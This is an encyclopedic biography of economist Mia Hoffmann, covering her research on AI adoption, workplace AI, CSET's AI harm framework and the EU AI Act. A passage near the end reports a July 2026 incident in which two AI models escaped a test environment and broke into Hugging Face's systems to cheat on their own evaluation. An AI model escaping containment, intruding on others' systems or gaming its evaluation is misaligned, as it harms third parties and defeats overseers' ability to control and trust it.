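# Mia Hoffmann: career and work on AI harms and European AI regulation

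## Education, Brussels and research on AI at work, to 2022

Mia Hoffmann is an economist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm and how the European Union regulates it. She is best known for her work on AI harms, especially a 2023 classification scheme written with Heather Frase and a 2025 report on how harm comes about. She published both at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. CSET employed her as a Research Fellow from November 2022 to October 2025 and now lists her as a Non-Resident Research Fellow.

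Hoffmann's work on harm is based on AI incidents, events in which an AI system plays a part in harm or a near miss, such as a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match. The European Union's law on AI, the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sets strict requirements for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when Hoffmann was about to start writing on AI in Brussels, and two of her papers from her years there criticise the draft.

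According to her staff page at Bruegel, the think tank where she later worked, Hoffmann took a BSc in International Economics at the University of Tübingen, with a semester at the Università di Torino, and then a master's degree in Economics at Lund University in Sweden. Her early research dealt with the effects of migration on economic growth and of childcare policy on bargaining within households. She interned at the German development bank DEG, where she worked on credit analysis and restructuring, and then joined the European Commission through its Blue Book traineeship scheme for graduates.

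Her post at the Commission was a traineeship in the Directorate-General for International Cooperation and Development. She did her research on AI at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels, where she was a research assistant in 2021, then a research analyst until August 2022. Some of her shorter biographies could easily give the impression that she worked on AI policy inside the Commission. CSET's mentions the Commission and Bruegel together, just before her research on AI adoption, and Tech Policy Press' *Mia Hoffmann* does much the same.

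At Bruegel she worked on a project called Future of Work and Inclusive Growth in Europe, with financial support from the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. Laura Nurski, who led the project, became her main co-author. Nurski has a doctorate in industrial organisation from KU Leuven and had built machine-learning models as a data scientist in finance and retail. Hoffmann's other subjects included burnout and the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on women. She testified about the pandemic's effects on women to the European Parliament's economic committee in October 2021.

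### Why European firms were slow to adopt AI

Hoffmann and Nurski first examined AI from the perspective of the staff who have to use it in Bruegel's *Workers can unlock the artificial intelligence revolution*, published in June 2021. They drew on research into technology acceptance, which holds that workers weigh how useful a system seems against the effort it will take, and that usefulness counts for more. AI is at a particular disadvantage when its reasoning is hidden, because a doctor who cannot see why the software disagrees with her assessment cannot judge which of them is right, and tends not to use it routinely. Hoffmann and Nurski therefore advised employers to involve staff in designing and testing a system before it goes into use.

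In the same post they wrote, without comment, that four in ten European businesses had adopted AI. By November they doubted that figure. In *What is holding back artificial intelligence adoption in Europe?*, Hoffmann and Nurski (2021) compared it with a Eurostat figure of 7%. Both figures came from official EU surveys covering the same period and countries.

| | Eurostat survey | European Commission survey |
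|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 142,000 | 9,640 |
| Average response rate | 74% | 7% |
| Kinds of AI in the questionnaire | 4 | 10 |
| Firms using any AI | 7% | 42% |
| Firms using language processing | about 3% | about 10% |
| Firms using autonomous robots | 2% | 9% |

Eurostat leaves out financial firms and firms with fewer than ten employees, but financial firms adopt AI at about the average rate and very small firms generally below it, so these exclusions could not have pushed Eurostat's figure down. Response rates were a better suspect. If 93 firms in 100 ignore a questionnaire about AI, the seven that reply probably include a good many that already use it. Definitions explained part of what was left, since the Commission's ten categories ran from fraud detection to artificial music, while Eurostat's four were narrow and overlapped. A wide gap remained even between matching categories,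 and Hoffmann and Nurski put that down to non-response as well. This is an inference: to test it one would need data on the firms that stayed silent. (Even the response rate is uncertain. A paper that Hoffmann published two weeks earlier puts it at 5%.)

The surveys were even less useful for ranking countries. Their national figures for language processing were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02), and Malta was at opposite ends of the two lists. Both surveys did find that language processing was more common in large firms than in small ones. Eurostat found it in 11% of large firms and 3% of small ones, while the Commission's survey found it in 16% and 8%.

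To explain the low uptake, Hoffmann and Nurski split AI progress into research, development and adoption. The distinction is useful because a shortage that severely limits one stage may hardly matter at another. For example, a developer needs large outside collections of French text to train a French chatbot. The French retailer that buys the chatbot needs its own old emails and chat logs to tune it to its customers. Similarly, venture capital funds start-ups, but an ordinary firm would benefit more from a tax deduction or a subsidy.

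The Commission's survey results were consistent with this. About 80% of firms named a lack of skills as an obstacle, and about as many named cost. Firms without AI were more likely than firms with it to report inadequate IT (74% against 68%), missing internal data (58% against 52%) and liability for damage caused by AI (63% against 55%) as obstacles. Hoffmann and Nurski defended using these answers despite the response rate, arguing that firms with an interest in AI know its obstacles best. That argument is reasonable for the list of obstacles but weaker for the comparison between the two groups, since the non-adopters who replied were presumably the ones interested in AI.

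In December 2021 they extended the comparison with the United States and China in Bruegel's *The triple constraint on artificial-intelligence advancement in Europe*. Europe had plenty of academic AI researchers, but its leading AI firms employed only around half as many as their American counterparts. In 2020 AI start-ups in the EU received less than a quarter of the venture capital that Chinese ones did, and less than a tenth of the American total. They judged finance to be Europe's most serious constraint and skills the main one for ordinary firms. They wanted governments to promote basic digitisation first, because firms need stored data to tune an algorithm. In the November brief they called the link between the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and slow AI progress unproven, and asked for a clear legal framework so that firms could estimate their risks.

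Adoption has risen since then. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) reports an average increase across Europe between 2021 and 2025, with small and medium-sized firms behind large ones in every country in the sample. In October 2026, 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms in a Eurobarometer survey reported using AI or algorithmic management, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). The match with the earlier 42% is a coincidence and does not show that adoption stood still, because the new survey covers a different set of firms and counts management software that may contain no AI.

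Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied obstacles to AI adoption using Eurostat's surveys of 2021 to 2025 for 15 EU countries. They find that low adoption has become more closely associated with mismatch problems (missing data, missing expertise, incompatible technology, or no evident use for AI) and less closely with cost and legal or privacy worries. This supports what Hoffmann and Nurski said about skills and internal data more than what they said about money and liability. The evidence isn't conclusive, since firms in the 2026 Eurobarometer still named high costs alongside skill shortages, and Cette and colleagues warn that using AI may itself make a firm notice the skills it lacks.

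### Biometric technology at work

Hoffmann's other paper of November 2021, *Biometric technologies at work*, dealt with how employers use AI. She wrote it with Mario Mariniello, a senior fellow at Bruegel. Hoffmann and Mariniello (2021) define biometric technology broadly, as AI that uses data on a person's body or behaviour to infer things such as their identity, mood, concentration or health. They sort the systems by the employer's purpose: security, recruitment, monitoring, or safety and wellbeing. They acknowledge that these categories overlap, and they report that many workplaces also use door-entry fingerprint readers to track attendance.

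Their assessment varies considerably by purpose. In recruitment, they doubt that some of the products work at all. Vendors of interview software assume that people everywhere show emotion in the same way, but a 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that facial expression depends heavily on context. In monitoring, the problem is often that the product works. Software from the American company Cogito tracks more than 200 signs of emotion during a call-centre conversation, prompts the agent to slow down or show more empathy, and alerts the supervisor when a customer is unhappy.

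Hoffmann and Mariniello saw the most promise in safety. One system they describe keeps a machine switched off until the worker's smartwatch confirms that she is wearing the right protective gear. But they found no sign that such devices had yet made European workplaces safer. They used industrial robots as a stand-in for digital equipment in general and showed that injury rates fell mostly before 2013–14, while most of the growth in robots came afterwards. Robots are a rough proxy for wristbands and cameras, and Hoffmann and Mariniello say the comparison is inconclusive.

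The draft AI Act already listed recruitment and the management of workers as high-risk. Hoffmann and Mariniello objected that it did not explain "through which mechanisms risk can arguably translate into harm for workers". Without that explanation, they argued, regulators cannot tell harmful uses from helpful ones, and employers cannot know which risks they ought to foresee. They also argued that removing bias is necessary but not enough, because unbiased monitoring may produce fairer assessments and still raise everyone's stress. Since the supplier of a system cannot foresee its effects in every workplace, they wanted larger employers to assess high-risk systems before adopting them, preferably with their staff, and to survey the staff afterwards. Hoffmann returned to the question of mechanisms in her 2025 CSET report, which identifies six for AI in general.

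### Algorithmic management and the social partners

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the nature and quality of jobs*, a July 2022 working paper with Nurski, is the fullest of her Bruegel texts on AI. It deals mainly with algorithmic management, the use of software to carry out managerial functions. Nurski and Hoffmann distinguish four forms: instructions on how to do the work, the scheduling of shifts and tasks, surveillance combined with evaluation and discipline, and coordination between tasks. They review existing studies to see how each form alters the balance between a job's demands and the resources it gives workers to cope with them, such as autonomy, skill and support from colleagues.

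Shift scheduling shows how the harm arises. Software forecasts demand from past data on weather, foot traffic or promotions, and the employer rosters just enough people to meet it, which removes quiet spells and makes each shift more intense. Because forecasts improve as the day approaches, employers also have a reason to publish rosters late. In one food distribution centre, workers learned by text message in the morning whether they had a shift that day. Other research in the review links such schedules to poor sleep and psychological distress among workers, and to anxiety and behavioural problems in their young children. These schedules disproportionately affect workers of colour in retail and food service, especially women. Yet retail stores with stable schedules kept their staff longer and sold more, so it is not clear that the practice benefits employers. Hoffmann returned to scheduling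 software in her 2025 report, with a case from Starbucks.

Across the four forms, Nurski and Hoffmann conclude that prescriptive systems do more damage than supportive ones. Anaesthetists who wore smart glasses that showed a patient's vital signs had less to keep track of at once, and their most common suggestion for improving the device was to add more information. Warehouse workers whose headsets dictate each step face a faster pace and learn little they could use elsewhere. The contrast is persuasive, but it rests on a narrative review of sources ranging from panel data to case studies, books and news articles. Such a review can show that a mechanism exists, but not how many European workers it affects or how large the average effect is.

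In the 2026 Eurobarometer, 36% of firms that use AI or algorithmic management said they use it to monitor performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling, The Brussels Times reports. Most of these firms called their use limited and experimental, and most firms in the survey said that people still make the decisions.

Nurski and Hoffmann use the review to argue for involving the social partners, the EU's term for trade unions and employers' organisations. Their argument is that technology does not determine its own effects. Managers and developers choose what a system measures and rewards, and they tend to install it first where workers have the least power to object. Cleaner data will not change this, and individual workers cannot be expected to understand and contest an algorithm on their own. That job therefore falls to unions and other collective representatives,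 who can change more the earlier they are involved.

Employers could also gain, because staff know things about the work that designers miss. A hotel's room-assignment software sent housekeepers first to the rooms of guests who had checked out. The housekeepers knew that guests who were staying on wanted a clean room by the afternoon, and complaints followed. London bus drivers saw that their scoring system marked them down for sharp braking even when the braking had prevented an accident, and some switched the system off at awkward moments.

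These examples show that consultation would have improved the software, but they are weaker evidence that unions protect job quality. For that claim, the paper relies largely on one case, a partly automated pharmaceutical dispensary where unions secured the staff's contracts and pay. The same project produced stronger evidence two months later. According to the summary in Bruegel's *New technologies in the workplace*, Janine Berg, Francis Green, Nurski and David Spencer found that introducing robots worsened job quality in three respects and improved it in one, and that some of the damage was greater where collective bargaining was below the median.

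Nurski and Hoffmann objected that the draft AI Act let providers of high-risk systems assess themselves and gave the social partners no role. They also thought its idea of risk was too narrow because it covered health, safety and fundamental rights but not work stress, isolation and insecure conditions. They preferred the proposed directive on platform work, which required platforms to consult workers and have humans review automated decisions. They urged the Commission to regulate algorithmic management in traditional sectors too, where it had already spread widely. The two discussed the research with Giuseppe Porcaro on Bruegel's podcast (*Artificial intelligence and job quality*, 2022) the day after the paper appeared. Hoffmann left the think tank that August.

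## Defining and classifying AI harm at CSET, 2022 to 2024

Hoffmann joined CSET in November 2022 and worked there with Heather Frase, the senior fellow who led its research on AI assessment. According to her CSET profile, Frase has a doctorate in materials science from the California Institute of Technology and spent 14 years at the Institute for Defense Analyses, where she led teams that planned what data to collect in operational tests of major defence systems. She spent another eight years on data analysis and machine learning for intelligence, defence and other federal contracts. Frase has since left CSET.

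CSET was already classifying AI incidents when Hoffmann arrived. Its first scheme, from 2021, drew on work by Helen Toner and Zachary Arnold. CSET had used it to classify 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit public archive built mainly from press reports. Hoffmann and Frase's job was to turn that experience into something other groups could use.

By mid-2023 several groups kept public lists of AI incidents. The AIID and its rival AIAAIC both showed a steep rise, but their totals were far apart. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) thought the gap likely came from different definitions of harm and different ways of collecting reports. Anyone who compares findings from the two lists may therefore be unable to tell where a difference comes from. A single definition was not realistic because ideas of harm vary with law and custom, so they proposed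 a common set of parts, the CSET AI Harm Framework. Each group defines the parts for its own purposes and documents its definitions so that others can see where two datasets match.

### What counts as AI harm

Under the framework, an incident is an AI harm only if it involves four things: an entity, a harm it experiences or could experience, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The entity can be a person, a company, a bridge or the natural environment.

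The link between the AI system and the harm is the most demanding part of the definition. The system need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase therefore exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI had nothing to do with the crash. They include the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its AI struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim late. The AI does not have to fail for a harm to count, so they also include deepfake pornography, where the software does what its user wants.

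CSET's annotators used a slightly looser test. Under their questions, listed in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, a harm is linked to AI if it "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently. This test is easier to apply because press reports seldom show what would have happened otherwise, but it also includes cases where the link is weaker, especially when a person made a decision between the AI's output and the harm.

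Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards, as with a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm cannot be observed directly. A child harmed by watching a violent video may cry, but the harm could also occur without tears. Hoffmann and Frase separate the two because people agree about tangible harm far more often. In October 2020, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some would call that an inconvenience, while others might say that the referee or the fans suffered distress.

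They also separate harm that occurred (a "harm event") from harm that could reasonably occur (a "harm issue"). Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, which CSET treats as a type of harm issue. If the junction is empty, it is still a harm issue, because the same fault could injure someone later. Studying events shows how well existing safeguards work, and studying issues gives developers a chance to fix a fault before it hurts anyone.

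In an explainer for policymakers, CSET further divided potential harm into probable, implied and speculative harm. Its example of implied harm is a 2020 study in which an AI under-diagnosed some groups of patients from X-rays. The researchers had trained the AI themselves on commonly used data, so they could not show that any system in use made the same mistakes. Speculative harm, such as an American AI system launching nuclear weapons by accident, involves no existing system and nobody currently exposed to it, so it lacks two of the framework's four elements. CSET still wanted governments to prepare for it.

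To adapt the framework, users first study their data and decide what they want to learn from it. They then define each element, add or drop categories, write down their choices, test the result on real incidents, and revise it. A vehicle depot that uses AI to schedule repairs might count lost time as a tangible harm. Users must also supply their own definition of AI, since the framework has none. As a result, two groups can both follow the framework and still produce data that cannot be combined, if one counts simple algorithms as AI and the other does not. Good documentation lets readers see such a mismatch, but the data still cannot be combined.

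### Annotating the AI Incident Database

CSET's own version is the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID. It covers machine learning and other contemporary AI techniques but leaves out rule-based and statistical algorithms. It therefore excludes a formula that for decades estimated kidney function with an adjustment for race, which understated the risk to Black patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. It would also exclude any of the shift-scheduling software Hoffmann had studied at Bruegel that runs on fixed rules.

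For tangible harm, the taxonomy requires a specific victim who is identifiable in principle. For intangible harm, a describable group is enough, such as people with Black-identifying names, which prompted more Google advertisements for criminal-record checks. The taxonomy records only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It does not separate intangible events from issues, because press reports often lack the necessary detail.

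A case from the report shows how the scheme works. In 2018 journalists discovered that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud based on a risk prediction system. Hoffmann and Frase identify one tangible and one intangible harm in the case. Annotators would ask the following main questions about it.

| Annotators' question | Answer for the Dutch case |
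|---|---|
| Did tangible harm occur? | Yes. Families lost their benefits and thousands of households fell into debt. |
| Did the incident involve an AI system? | Yes, if the system learned from data. "Maybe", if the reports leave open whether it followed fixed rules. |
| Is there a direct link to the system? | Yes. The system produced the false accusations. |
| Is there an identifiable victim? | Yes, each family. |
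| Level of tangible harm | Harm event |
| Was there differential treatment? | Yes. The system treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor. |
| Is there a describable group of victims? | Yes, immigrant families. |
| Did the incident affect access to public services? | Yes, to childcare benefits. |

The scheme records the discrimination separately from the debt, so a researcher who studies bias can find the case without searching through every financial loss. But it does not rate how serious the damage was, so one family's missed payment would be a harm event, just like the ruin of thousands. CSET's first taxonomy rated severity but mixed real and potential harm. According to the AI Incident Database, its "critical" harm includes both incidents that killed many people and incidents that almost did. Hoffmann and Frase separated real harm from potential harm and left severity and spread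 for later work.

Two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. CSET had finished annotating about 70 incidents by September 2023, when Hoffmann and Frase summarised the project for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports a final total of more than 200, while CSET's documentation reports nearly 300 between June 2022 and June 2024, when the annotation stopped.

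Many of these incidents did not meet CSET's definition of AI harm, and the share that did varied by sector. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of 16 law enforcement incidents met the definition, compared with 6 of 15 in education and 7 of 15 in health and social work. Race was the most common basis for differential treatment, with 43 incidents, 37 of which met the definition.

These figures do not show how common each type of harm is. Hoffmann acknowledges that CSET did not choose the incidents at random, so they are not a representative sample of the database. Newsworthy events are also more likely to enter the database, and in March 2023 more than 99% of its reports were in English. It includes allegations, and *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that entries are not judgements on whether every factual claim is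 true. The annotations are better suited to studying how harm comes about, and Hoffmann used them in 2025 to identify six harm mechanisms.

### Gaps in the categories

The *AI Incident Tracker*, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has since built on the taxonomy. It uses a language model to rate the harm in each AIID incident across 13 categories, ten of them based on CSET's. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker also rates severity on five levels from negligible to catastrophic, which fills the gap that Hoffmann and Frase had left.

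Hoffmann and Frase mention psychological harm several times but deliberately left it out of the taxonomy for the AIID. They chose intangible harms that were frequent in the database, of interest to policymakers and fairly easy to assess. This choice makes the data more consistent, but it also means the taxonomy is most likely to miss the harms that are hardest to see in a news report.

CSET's annotators filed child sexual abuse material under detrimental content, together with misinformation and scam emails, and noted separately whether the incident involved a minor. MIT's new category makes these cases easier to find. CSET's scheme has a deeper problem with epistemic harm, which is about how content affects the people who see it. CSET counts detrimental content as a type of intangible harm, but its guidance for annotators describes such content as often harmless in itself, so the category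 covers what a system produced rather than its effect.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), by Abercrombie, Benbouzid and other volunteers, identifies similar gaps. It sorts harms into nine types and 69 subcategories, based on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC repository. It includes ordinary algorithms and automation, so the kidney formula would qualify. The group argues that existing taxonomies mostly serve practitioners and governments and overlook the wider public. By the group's comparison, CSET's framework covers six of the nine types and lacks psychological harm, reputational harm and loss of autonomy.

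This criticism is a little harsh on the first two, because Hoffmann and Frase suggest them as categories that users could add. But they do omit autonomy. Abercrombie and colleagues define loss of autonomy as a restriction on people's ability to make decisions or to control their identity and output, which would cover much of what Hoffmann had described in workplaces. The taxonomy she helped write at CSET has much the same gap as the draft AI Act, which she and Nurski had criticised for overlooking work stress.

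However, a longer list is harder to apply consistently. Abercrombie and colleagues made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and used a statistical measure of agreement to find definitions that caused confusion. They had not yet tested the taxonomy with anyone outside their working group. CSET applied fewer categories to many more incidents. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more about intangible harm but do not say by how much, so it is hard to judge how much the shorter list improved consistency.

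### AI in elections

The framework's suggested categories include harm to democratic norms. In December 2023, Hoffmann and Frase wrote an article on AI in election administration with Edgardo Cortés and Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University School of Law. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to US senators, Norden (2023) said the center had already spent more than a year studying AI and American democracy with technical experts and election officials.

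*Safeguards for Using Artificial Intelligence in Election Administration* (2023) covers the benefits and risks of using AI to run elections, according to CSET. This is a separate issue from deepfakes and propaganda. Brookings reports that election offices use AI to verify postal ballots, remove names from voter records and draw district lines. An error in verifying ballots or removing names could keep an eligible person from voting, even if no one tried to deceive them.

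Frase also wrote a paper with Ren Bin Lee Dixon on how to collect reports of AI incidents, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (March 2024). A follow-up set out the key components of an incident. Hoffmann did not co-write either paper, but she later made her own case for incident reporting.

In October 2024 Hoffmann commented on AI's influence on voters. A week before the US presidential election, Chow (2024) concluded in a TIME article, *AI's Underwhelming Impact on the 2024 Elections*, that fears of AI derailing the vote appeared overblown. US intelligence agencies had found that generative AI sped up foreign influence operations but did not revolutionise them, and Meta had reported only incremental gains for such campaigns. Researchers at Purdue University had logged more than 500 incidents involving political deepfakes, most of them satire, education or commentary.

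Hoffmann was less confident, mainly because outsiders could no longer check. Twitter had ended free access to its data, and Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow misinformation on Facebook and Instagram. "We're at the mercy of what these companies share with us," she told Chow. She also worried about encrypted apps such as WhatsApp, where fact-checkers cannot easily see misinformation aimed at immigrant communities. Her argument is a good reason to distrust firm conclusions about AI's effect, including reassuring ones from the platforms, but it is not evidence that the effect was large, and she did not claim that it was. She did expect the threat to grow, and expected that identifying and debunking influence campaigns would then take more time and money.

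## Explaining and assessing the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2025

Alongside her work on incidents, Hoffmann wrote CSET's introductions to European AI law. *The EU AI Act: A Primer* (CSET, 2023), published that September, was meant for newcomers and for readers who had lost track of two years of negotiations. She updated it in January 2024, after the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement. On 1 August 2024, the day the law came into force, she explained the final text in CSET's *The Finalized EU AI Act*. CSET called her its "resident EU expert" in *Out of Balance* (2025), a notice of one of her later op-eds.

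### How the Act assigns risk

The Act applies to developers and to deployers (the organisations that use a system) whenever the system or its output reaches the EU, wherever they are based. It exempts military and national security uses, scientific research and personal use. Hoffmann also noted that it doesn't cover exports, so a European firm may build a system banned in the EU and sell it abroad.

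The risk level of a single-purpose system depends on its use. Most systems, such as spam filters, pose minimal risk and face no requirements. Chatbots and image generators pose a transparency risk, so people must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. At the highest risk level, the final text bans eight practices. The only bans common to the 2023 drafts were on manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring (judging people by their social behaviour).

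One of the later bans covers emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban and its exceptions are close to what Hoffmann and Mariniello had concluded at Bruegel.

Most of the Act's requirements concern high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and medical devices. The others are high-risk because they serve one of 25 sensitive uses in eight areas, including recruitment, policing and border control, and materially influence a decision. In Hoffmann's example, a tool that only copies university applicants' names and addresses into a database is low-risk, although admissions are a sensitive area.

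The developer of a high-risk system must check the training data, document how the system works, manage its risks for as long as it is in use, report serious incidents and register the system in an EU database. Most developers certify their own compliance, an arrangement that Hoffmann and Nurski had criticised in 2022.

Many deployers, including hospitals, schools, banks and public agencies, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. In 2023 this was still only a demand by the Parliament. Hoffmann explained the reasoning using the example of signature-verification software, where a mistake has very different consequences when someone is voting by post than when someone is renewing a driving licence.

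Because a GPAI model has no single use, the Act classifies these models by their capabilities. All GPAI developers must respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. They must also document their models and give the firms that build on them the information they need to comply. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities or wide use could threaten public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations), and the Commission can designate further models by criteria such as the number of users. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, manage the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Hoffmann presented the threshold as a stopgap until better tests exist, and by late 2025 she had stronger doubts about compute as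 a measure of risk.

These rules are the biggest difference between her two texts. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no provisions for such models, and in September 2023 the Council and the Parliament both wanted to treat them much like high-risk systems. The January update reported a compromise with two tiers but no threshold yet. Open-source developers also have lighter obligations than the primer had suggested. If their models pose no systemic risk, they need only comply with copyright law and summarise their training data.

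Hoffmann's 2024 article appears to overstate one of the Act's requirements. She wrote that, outside law enforcement and border management, two competent people must review and confirm any decision based on a high-risk system's output. Article 14(5) appears to require this only for remote biometric identification, for example when cameras match a passer-by to a watchlist. On her reading, a bank would need two employees to confirm every loan decision that relies on credit-scoring software, while on the narrower reading it would need competent human oversight but not confirmation by two people.

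### Her judgements on the law

In the primer, Hoffmann wrote that the Act's use-based approach "fails when confronted with" generative AI and foundation models, the large models that others build on. The Commission had drafted its proposal before these models became prominent. The approach also fits them poorly because their developers don't choose what the models will be used for, and the firms that do choose may know too little about the models to comply.

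The legislators evidently saw the problem too, since they gave general-purpose models separate rules and required their developers to share information. But "fails" is a little strong, because the original approach still works for companies that put these models to a specific use. A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool on one, for example, is answerable for a high-risk use.

The influence of her work on harm is clearest in her writing about incident reports. She argued that testing and risk management cannot prevent every harm, so developers and regulators have to learn from the harm that does occur, and that systematic tracking would become "a vital source of information". The 2023 drafts defined serious incidents broadly enough to include events that might have led to serious damage, much like the near misses in CSET's harm framework. Mandatory reports could also reveal incidents that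 never reach the press, most of which the AIID misses. The Commission planned to judge the Act partly by the number of incidents, but a rising number could mean more harm or better reporting.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much this depends on companies coming forward. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act did require a report in this case but may not in future ones. This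 makes Hoffmann's expectation that the Act would deliver incident reports look optimistic, but it doesn't weaken her case for them.

She was more cautious about the law as a whole. In 2023 she wrote that its impact would depend on how seriously the EU and its member states implemented it, and that much of the power would lie with the standards bodies, which decide what "accurate enough" or "fair enough" means in practice. A year later she added that the legislators had rushed to finish the text before the European elections and left many provisions vague. The AI Office, the Commission's new unit for implementing the Act, had more than 100 tasks to carry out.

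### Her forecasts and the record to late 2026

The timetable in Hoffmann's 2024 article was correct at the time, but the EU has since changed part of it. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), took effect on 27 July 2026. The first high-risk rules had been due six days later.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 article | Position in early December 2026 |
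|---|---|---|
| Bans | 2 February 2025 | Eight apply; a ninth followed on 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of GPAI developers | 2 August 2025 | Apply; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency for chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Apply |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | Start on 2 August 2028 |

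The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new date for high-risk uses. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), which reports a Commission statement, gives the same months for both postponements. The ninth ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*.

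Hoffmann expected the Act to have little visible effect before 2026, and she was largely right. The bans and the GPAI duties both began in 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the GPAI duties for another year. The clearest effect in 2025 was that most of the leading Western AI companies signed the voluntary Code of Practice. Even 2026 proved too early for high-risk systems, which carry most of the requirements.

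She also reported that the European standards bodies were not expected to finish harmonised standards before 2027. These standards turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones, and without them developers can't be sure what will count as compliance. The postponement is consistent with that forecast but doesn't prove it right. The Commission had wanted to tie the new deadlines to the standards, but the final law sets fixed dates, which the law firm Paul Weiss says will apply whether or not the standards are ready. If they aren't ready, the problem she identified could return in December 2027.

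Her third forecast was that the EU and its member states would struggle to attract the necessary talent. In 2024 the AI Office had 140 staff and €46.5 million. Stan reports that by July 2026 the unit responsible for evaluating advanced models had 36 people. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism in the autumn that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. This supports her worry about capacity better than her specific point about recruitment, because the unit may be small as much for lack of money as for lack of candidates.

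The national authorities are further behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. These authorities will handle much of the enforcement of the high-risk rules.

The Commission now has considerable powers over GPAI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, and order corrective measures, including a model's withdrawal from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. An open letter that month urged EU leaders to go further if necessary,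 by evaluating models, fining developers and removing models from the market. It also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, which the EU has little capacity to verify. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers reach when a model causes trouble during testing.

### The Code of Practice

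The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but it gives little detail on how. The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Hoffmann analysed the safety chapter at the end of that month in a post for CSET, *AI Safety under the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). She explained that companies have a strong reason to sign because regulators will presume that a developer who follows the Code also complies with the Act.

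Under the safety chapter, a developer has to assess a model before releasing it or updating it significantly. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer describes how it could lead to harm, then gathers evidence from the literature, incident databases and its own tests. These tests include "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and studies of how much the model helps people do dangerous things. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If a risk is above the limit, the developer has to reduce it and repeat the assessment before release.

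Hoffmann considered the advance limits critical. Developers choose these limits but can't relax them when a release date approaches and commercial pressure is greatest. She cited assessments showing that almost none of the leading companies had defined such limits, and another report in which fewer than half of the firms reviewed described substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. She concluded that the chapter went far beyond industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

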